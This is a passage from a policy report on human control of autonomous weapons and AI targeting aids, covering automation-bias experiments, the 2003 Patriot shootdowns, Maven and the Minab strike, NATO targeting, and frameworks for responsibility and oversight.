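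In most rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, respondents gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training", and whether the advice was correct.

Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Respondents who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

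A person who switches may be correcting a mistake, so switching alone does not show automation bias. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured errors directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could verify the answer by eye.

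The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

These figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. The paper describes its count as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent, but its total of 516 cadet rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the total covers all of those rounds, it includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no right answer to abandon. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the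 time, because many of those respondents may have kept a correct answer that the AI shared.

The study is still evidence that future officers are susceptible to automation bias, though they may be less prone to it than civilians of their age. It doesn't show how they would behave when tired or under fire, and it did not test whether people overlook a danger when the software gives no alert.

Reducing a weapon's error rate may make its operator less likely to catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 999 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

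People can also trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them automatically and can recommend or carry out an engagement while a crew supervises. US batteries made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report.

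The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The most detailed public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

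The crew had the authority to hold fire, and a minute is long enough for three of the 20-second checks in the example above. But they had little to check the software's label against. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had not loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.

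The crew also did not understand how the software might be wrong. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and were so broad that a landing jet could meet them. The Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

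A crew can follow every instruction and still fail to exercise meaningful control, as the downing of the Tornado shows. US Central Command stressed the transponder failure. It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

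On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Central Command's public summary stated that soldiers had violated launch procedures but gave no further detail, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about what the operators knew or could have done.

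The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, traced part of the problem to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war. Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. When harmless objects vastly outnumber targets, as in the earlier example with 196 civilian objects, at least one misclassification becomes likely even if the error rate is low. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

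Hawley found that operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach operator training. Units practised "rote drills" and often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argued against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what they were trained to do. His argument shifts much of the responsibility to people who made decisions years before the war.

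### AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

More recent evidence comes from software that suggests targets to human operators. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, because they cannot attack by themselves. They are relevant because they depend on a person to catch mistakes, often quickly.

Israel used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate target recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they suggest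 that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

These accounts rely on interviews and official statements, not published records of individual reviews, so they cannot establish how long a typical review took. The explanation about commanders, even if correct, would not show that reviewers had adequate control. Suppose the software's confidence scores are accurate and a commander lowers the threshold for accepting suggestions from 95% confidence to 80%. Out of every 100 suggestions at the threshold, reviewers would then have 20 errors to catch instead of 5.

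Senior US officials confirmed that the Pentagon relied on the AI system Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

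A pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself prove that human operators lacked control. Many people can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared some of them before the war. About 42 reviewers on duty around the clock could give each target an hour.

The number of reviewers matters more, and Maven's main attraction is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed over 2,000 support staff. If 20 people had each worked one 12-hour shift to handle all 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 14 minutes of staff time. This figure is only illustrative because neither O'Connor nor Klare gives the actual staffing or review times.

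The clearest known failure of review occurred on the first day, when US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report from March that a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was outdated.

Reports conflict about AI's part in the strike. Officials initially considered an error by an AI targeting system unlikely, according to the law and policy forum Just Security. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*,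 a headline that overstates what the officials said. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Petraeus may well be right, but all of these accounts are compatible with a human making the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Public sources showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. More time with the old file would not have helped the reviewers without a recent image or a reason to ask for one.

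Some people apparently knew the data was unreliable. Three sources told CNN that there were repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials' decision to bypass them contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, the people who understood the problem had no authority to make anyone fix it, and the people who approved the strike didn't know about it.

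### How much do training, design and workload limits help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that militaries prepared operators badly in the Patriot and Minab cases, and that better preparation would help. The evidence partly supports this, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better preparation would help.

The West Point results suggest that training may help people reject wrong advice, but the study compared existing groups of cadets and civilians and did not test a course. The difference between them could also reflect the cadets' selective admissions process or the timing of the survey, which cadets took in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Even if training explained the whole adjusted difference, it would reduce the rate at which people follow wrong advice by only a little over half. At the cadets' rate, an operator would still accept about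 one in twelve wrong recommendations.

The earlier survey suggests that a short course could backfire. People with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice more than people with almost none, and reliance fell only among those with a lot. The survey did not follow people as they learned, but its results are a reason for militaries to measure a course's effects before relying on the course. Training on specific failures seems more promising than general lessons about AI. Hawley reports that, after the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises".

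Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues do not say how large these effects are.

Their experiment hints at a useful design. Respondents had to identify the aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, so they had their own answer to compare with it. A Patriot crew, by contrast, saw the software's label from the start. Operators who see the label first may be more prone to automation bias than the survey figures suggest, and asking for their own judgement first might help. But this would take time, which an air-defence crew may not have.

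Workload limits have the clearest rationale, but little direct evidence supports them. The closest evidence comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the figure does not isolate the effect of time pressure. In the illustrative time budget, adding a second operator cuts wrongful attacks from 13.8 an hour to 3, but that result depends on invented detection rates and on both operators staying alert.

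The risk of slowing down depends on the target. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If crews had waited for certainty, some missiles might have got through. In planned strikes, a building on a target list will usually still be there the next day, so a commander can limit the number of strikes to what reviewers have time to check and require a recent image of each site before anyone approves an attack.

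## Can control be shared across an organisation?

Much of what went wrong in the Patriot and Minab cases happened before anyone approved an attack, and involved trainers, analysts, planners and software designers. Socio-technical writers start with these people and treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. On this view, an operator's knowledge and care do not alone determine whether an attack is well controlled.

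### The decisions before a strike

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces choose and attack targets. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, spoke to more than 50 practitioners and took part in targeting courses and exercises. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries had commissioned the work.

The six phases of the process follow a political decision by the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member states. The Council decides that military intervention is necessary, sets its aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots.

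1. Objectives: the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the political aims into military tasks and passes on limits, including limits on collateral damage.
2. Target development: intelligence staff study how the enemy's systems work and propose targets, which can take months. Staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that attacking each target would be lawful and useful. Legal, political and other advisers discuss the targets with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.
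3. Capabilities analysis: specialists recommend a weapon for each target and estimate the collateral damage, which helps the commander judge proportionality.
4. Commander's decision: the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, naval or special operations forces.
5. Mission planning and execution: the assigned force goes through similar steps in more detail and then attacks.
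6. Assessment: staff examine whether the attack was effective and lawful, and their findings feed into the next round of objectives.

Nobody uses a weapon until the fifth phase, and even then the person who releases it may decide very little. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud, with satellite-guided bombs. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a damage estimate and a recommended weapon, and flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

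Taken alone, the pilot's part looks a lot like pressing a button because a computer prompts it, which Roff and Moyes refused to call control. One could reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it. Ekelhof thinks this dispute is about the wrong person, because other people made the critical judgements earlier. She proposes asking whether the military organisation controls its targeting decisions, and calls this "distributed control". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli later mapped such decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (UNIDIR, 2020).

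The F-16 case is good evidence that humans can control an attack even if the person releasing the weapon knows little, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. NATO staff chose the compound, checked the intelligence on it and estimated the harm from striking it. Staff who send an autonomous weapon to search for mobile missile launchers cannot select and check each launcher this way, so they can only predict the harm from striking whatever the weapon finds.

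The process also needs time. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Unexpected targets go through a compressed version of the process. Systems acting in self-defence do not go through the elaborate version. For example, no targeting board considered the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003. Ekelhof therefore leaves such systems out of her analysis.

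Software also plays a part in the early phases of targeting. Ekelhof warned in 2018 that software that determines what analysts see could influence the target list at least as much as an autonomous weapon influences an attack. Militaries are increasingly adding AI decision support to the targeting cycle, according to *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS.

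### The responsibility gap

Autonomous machines may make it harder to hold anyone responsible for an attack. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, assuming they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that neither may be able to predict a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns, so blaming them would be unfair.

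Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee this choice, and may have warned that the weapon could make choices like it. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The weapon chose it, but punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

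The argument is strongest for weapons that learn and act in ways nobody could foresee. It applies much less to a Harpy, which compares radar signals with a stored library. One reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon has accepted the risk, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. This reply holds only if the commander knows how unpredictable the weapon is.

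### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the conditions control must meet to prevent a responsibility gap. It builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone in danger fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper adapts both requirements, treating a weapon and the people around it as part of the process through which humans act.

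The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are near a target. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, the system tracks that fact if two things are true:

- If children were present, it would report them.
- If children were not present, it would not report them.

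The system must also respond to the commander's reasons. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the system has to stop the attack, and if the commander's reasons change, the system's behaviour has to change with them.

A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition, because tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A probabilistic system can still meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

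The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, deploying or operating the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Their responsibility may come from an earlier decision. Drunk drivers, for example, may be unable to control their cars at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, users of an automated system should check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible.

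A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon recognises tanks by the mud around them, and knows who will have to answer for the result, but uses it anyway because nothing better is available. The commander's knowledge satisfies the tracing condition, but the weapon fails the tracking condition because it may strike a muddy tractor and ignore a clean tank, whatever the commander wants.

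Tracing can fail even when a weapon responds to the right facts and reasons. Its programmers may know its limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this split creates a responsibility gap. The Patriot programme came close to the same split, since the Army's testers knew about the misclassified aircraft while Patriot crews had learned to trust the system.

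Both conditions can be met during a war crime. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and chooses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a weapon is under meaningful human control, because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

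*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues instead that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action. The criminal's weapon would presumably fail this test. The paper adds that tracking can help identify who is responsible only if different people have different reasons to act, which many versions of consequentialism deny. The practical difference may be small for weapons, because the law of armed conflict already specifies many of the reasons that an attack must respect, whoever launches it.

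### A scale of reasons

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should follow, as long as they are human. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) presents a scale that orders these reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, using the example of cars that switch between human and automated driving. A driver's intention to brake now is very close, or "proximal". A plan to be home by six is further away, and a society's norm against endangering pedestrians is further still, or "distal".

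Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted a stricter idea of control than the one common in traffic psychology, where a driver could count as in control just because the car follows the driver's very broad plan. By the looser standard, a general who names an objective would control every weapon that pursues it.

The table below applies the scale to an imaginary weapon that hunts radars, from the most proximal reason to the most distal.

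| Whose reason | Example | How it reaches the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Stop, a vehicle has pulled up beside the radar | Abort command |
| Mission commander | Clear a route for tomorrow's aircraft | Search area, target type and time limit |
| Designer | Avoid attacks based on a doubtful match | Minimum confidence needed to fire |
| Legislator | Protect civilians | Laws that bind designers and commanders |
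| Society | Human life matters, including the enemy's | Pressure on legislators and armed forces |

All of these people can have some control over the same weapon at once, including some who will never see it. Their reasons can conflict, for instance if the supervisor wants to continue an attack that the designer's confidence limit blocks. The supervisor's reason is closer to the weapon's behaviour, but it is not necessarily better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make moral choices about which reasons a system should follow.

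### Two levels of control

The philosopher Steven Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account with tracking and tracing by distinguishing two levels of control. At the operational level, planners decide where, when and against what a weapon may act, much as they do for a pilot. At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the planners' reasons and understandable to people. Both levels are needed because a careful plan fails if the weapon behaves unexpectedly, and even a well-designed weapon can do great harm in the wrong place. Umbrello therefore wants the people who plan operations to join the design teams.

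The two levels can also help investigators decide where to look after a weapon kills civilians. If the deaths are within what planners had accepted as proportionate, responsibility traces back to the planning. If they exceed that, investigators have to ask whether the designers made the weapon responsive to the planners' intentions and whether the people who chose it understood its limits.

Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem if both levels of control are in place, because a weapon, like a soldier, acts within a larger plan. That condition is hard to meet, and he concedes that planning may not provide enough control over ground weapons, which face changing situations at close range.

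### Turning the theory into requirements

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that developers could act on. Their examples were automated vehicles and hiring software, so this report's applications to weapons are only illustrations.

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate. A weapon's domain might include open sea and exclude any place where soldiers could be trying to surrender.
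- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If a supervisor thinks "vehicle" means a military vehicle and the software includes tractors, the weapon lacks this property.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A record of who set each mission's limits would help.

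The tracing condition requires someone to understand the system but does not explicitly require that they have the power to change anything. The property about authority adds that requirement. The people who reportedly warned about old intelligence before the Minab strike understood the danger but lacked the power to change anything.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework meant for autonomous systems in any domain rather than weapons in particular. Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, drew on work about defence, automated driving and healthcare, and illustrates the framework with AI that helps diagnose patients.

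Calvert arranges the people who influence a system by their distance from it. The user and the machine are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Designers, manufacturers and trainers are further out, and governments, regulators and society are furthest away. Developers then ask what each group can influence and whether it has the knowledge to do so. In the framework, control can improve over time if users and software learn from experience, or if people outside retrain the users and update the software.

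Weapon software that learns from experience may drift from the targets a commander authorised. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because people must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

Much of the practical work still concerns cars. One example is Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). Cars are an easier case in at least one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that road planners can put automated vehicles and cyclists in separate lanes. A commander can choose a quiet area for an autonomous weapon, but the enemy may have good reason to bring civilians or decoys into it.

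### Control over a weapon's life cycle

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, makes a similar case in writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Trabucco imagines a drone strike that goes ahead while the operator is still deliberating, and argues that people should also look for human control in three stages of a weapon's life.

During design and development, engineers set limits on the weapon's behaviour and prepare it for unexpected conditions. During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use it in a particular environment. Trabucco thinks the debate neglects operational planning, although the risk to civilians is much lower at sea or in a desert than in a city. During tactical planning and engagement, operators approve or supervise attacks.

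Decisions at one stage affect what people can do later. An operator may decide differently if a display shows a 95% chance that a target is hostile than if it shows a 5% chance that it is not, though the information is the same. The display's designer may therefore have some influence over the strike. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer" who can control the weapon only if its design allows it.

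Trabucco argues that requiring a person to approve every attack would give up much of the advantage of autonomy, and that supervision alone is unlikely to be enough. Control therefore depends heavily on the earlier stages. But Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together amount to meaningful human control, and leaves open whether developers' decisions provide enough of it.

### If everyone has some control, does anyone?

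Many people are involved in building and using an autonomous weapon. Trabucco notes that this "many hands problem" usually comes up in discussions of blame, but suggests that it is also an opportunity, since each person can build in some control. The number of people involved also supports the main objection to the socio-technical view, because each may assume that someone else has checked the target, and afterwards each can truthfully say that the attack was not their decision alone.

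Additional checks can fail to reduce errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reviewer catches 80% of mistaken targets. Three careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if all three rely on the same outdated file, a mistake in it may get past them all. And if each reviewer relaxes because two others are also checking, and catches only 40%, the three together miss about 22% (0.6³), slightly more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss.

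The Minab strike resembles the case of the outdated file. To catch this problem, NATO's process has staff check the intelligence behind a target before they nominate it, and Ekelhof warns that skipping this check could lead to violations of the law. If the reports about Minab are right, officials bypassed the equivalent check. Sharing control gave more people a chance to notice the mistake, but it did not ensure that anyone would act on it.

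One answer to the objection is that an organisation can share the work without sharing the final responsibility. In NATO's process, many people prepare the target list, but one commander approves it. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, applies this to autonomous weapons. He argues that commanders who follow the procedure will use a weapon only where it can carry out their intentions, and that if they use it elsewhere, they are clearly at fault. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision shortly before each attack.

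Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person close to the attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Official procedures can make the general responsible for all of this without ensuring that the general understands it.

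A government could still declare the commander liable for whatever happens, so that there would always be someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that it is unfair to blame people who lacked the relevant knowledge and opportunity, and that courts may find such liability hard to enforce. Liability would also do little to prevent mistakes by a commander who does not know what to look for.

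A better reply is to make particular people responsible for particular risks and give them the knowledge and authority they need. One officer could be responsible for checking the age of the intelligence, with the power to hold back any target whose file is old. An engineer could be responsible for known recognition errors and making sure crews train on them. These jobs correspond to failures in the Minab and Patriot cases. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Work on tracking, tracing and life cycles is mostly conceptual and does not measure whether organisations that meet its conditions make fewer mistakes.

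This reply also does not remove Sparrow's worry about unforeseeable behaviour. Under the tracing condition, a military that cannot find anyone who understands a weapon well enough should not use it, or should use it only in conditions that someone does understand. But the military would be judging itself, often under pressure to field the weapon, unless its officers had to answer to a forum that could question them.

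## What does the governance view add?

An officer who must answer to a court, an auditor or a parliament has a reason to learn a weapon's limits before using it. Governance writers therefore treat the institutions that can demand answers as part of control. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2020) proposes a Framework for Comprehensive Human Oversight based on this idea. Santoni de Sio also helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions. Verdiesen later extended the framework in her Delft doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024).

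### Responsibility, accountability, control and oversight

Verdiesen distinguishes responsibility from accountability, although people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. For example, an engineer has a forward-looking responsibility to pilots to make sure a missile battery recognises friendly aircraft. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened and includes accountability, blameworthiness and legal liability.

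Holding someone accountable requires less than blaming them. Blaming someone fairly requires reason to think they were capable of acting responsibly, contributed to the outcome, and did something wrong or failed to prevent it. An accountable person only has to explain their conduct, and the explanation may show that they did nothing wrong, as when a commander has to account for a strike that turns out to have been lawful.

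Verdiesen uses the definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, the US crew was not accountable to the British inquiry into the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, because the inquiry could judge what the crew had done but could not punish US soldiers or rewrite their training.

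Courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies can serve as forums. Verdiesen leaves out campaign groups and the general public because they have no formal process and cannot impose sanctions.

Accountability is only one form of control, because orders, laws and directives also control what people do without making anyone explain themselves. Oversight is the supervision that makes accountability possible, and institutions can exercise it before or after a weapon is used. Verdiesen prefers the term "human oversight" partly because engineers and soldiers usually take "control" to mean the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has over a weapon in flight that cannot be recalled.

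### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen describes three ways in which an autonomous weapon could prevent people from giving a proper account of an attack.

- **Technical gap.** Nobody can retrieve the information about what the machine decided, for example because the only log was on a munition that exploded.
- **Socio-technical gap.** An expert could interpret the machine's behaviour, but the operator lacks the skill, the knowledge or the motivation to do so.
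- **Governance gap.** The operator could give a good account, but no institution presses operators, commanders or engineers to give one.

The governance gap also harms junior staff, because without a suitable institution they have no protection from blame for decisions or omissions higher up. After the Patriot incidents, a forum that could question only the crews would have missed the people who taught them to trust the system.

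These gaps differ from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow feared, in which nobody would deserve blame for what a machine did. Verdiesen points out that many writers say "accountability gap" when they mean this problem. Closing one gap may leave the other open. For example, if a commander gave a court a complete and honest account showing that nobody could have foreseen the attack, the court would understand what happened but still have nobody to punish.

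### Nine cells

The framework is a grid with three layers, each divided into cells for the periods before, during and after deployment. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who use it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people. Verdiesen and colleagues looked for a control mechanism for each cell, first in academic literature and then in Dutch military practice.

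| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervision: mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Nothing in the literature; in Dutch practice, the targeting process | Review: evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Control measures: rules of engagement, chain of command, area of responsibility | Ongoing control: forward air controller | Account of conduct: after-action report |
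| Technical | Input: weapon control status | Feedback: guidance of some missiles | Output: battle damage assessment |

In the left-hand column, each instrument limits the one below it. A mandate sets out the tasks of a mission but contains nothing specific about weapons. Commanders base the rules of engagement on the mandate. Those rules determine the options for the weapon control status, which sets how much control people keep over firing.

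In the middle column, a forward air controller can apply different levels of control to a weapon's release. After launch, some missiles can correct their course, but most weapons have no feedback.

After an attack, information moves back up the grid. A battle damage assessment records the effect on the target and any collateral damage, and feeds into the after-action report. Dutch forces file such a report each time they use a weapon, and the military police pass it to the public prosecution service. The government also evaluates each finished mission for parliament and publishes the result, including how often forces used weapons. It sometimes orders a second evaluation five years later, but does not have to.

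Verdiesen finds that the lessons of these evaluations are often missing from the next mandate. A likely reason is that individual countries conduct the evaluations while the UN or NATO writes the mandate, and one country's view is hard to fit into a multilateral document. Lessons are easier to apply in the lower layers, where the armed forces can change their own rules and procedures.

### What is missing while the weapon is in use

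Applying the grid to autonomous weapons exposes two gaps, both in the middle column. In the socio-technical layer, people choose the weapon's goal in advance but do not control the actions it takes to reach that goal. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors those actions.

The socio-technical gap follows partly from the definition of autonomous weapons that Verdiesen adopts from two Dutch advisory bodies, under which humans cannot stop an attack after launch. The GGE's description is broader and includes weapons with an abort command. Verdiesen considers it an open question how well people can supervise weapons they can still influence, given the weapons' speed and complexity.

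Whether there is a governance gap depends on what counts as oversight. The Dutch targeting process fills the gap only if oversight can be internal, because the military runs the process without an independent monitor. Military courts can judge violations, but only after they occur.

"During deployment" is also ambiguous. Most of the targeting process takes place before anyone releases a weapon, as Ekelhof's account of NATO showed, so it belongs in the "during deployment" cell only if "deployment" means the whole mission and not just the weapon's flight. Which meaning applies affects what remedies are possible. An outside inspector could examine target lists during a six-month mission, but no institution can deliberate during a three-minute attack. Only an operator or the software can act that quickly, so an institution can influence the attack only through rules it set earlier.

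### Why the governance layer matters most

Verdiesen calls the governance level the most important for oversight, arguing that accountability needs strong mechanisms for examining a system's behaviour, discussing it and checking it against human values and norms, and that people have to design institutions for this purpose.

That is a claim about accountability, and it does not show that institutions prevent more mistakes than engineers or operators do. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the commander prevented most wrong engagements by choosing a quieter area. A forum such as a court or auditor does not make that choice, but it can require commanders to justify it, which gives them a reason to count the civilian objects in an area before choosing it.

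Verdiesen thinks other accounts of human control disregard the governance layer. In one of them, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that humans should keep three roles. A person should act as a fail-safe against malfunctions, as an "accountability attractor" to whom the law can assign criminal responsibility, and as the moral agent behind decisions about people's lives.

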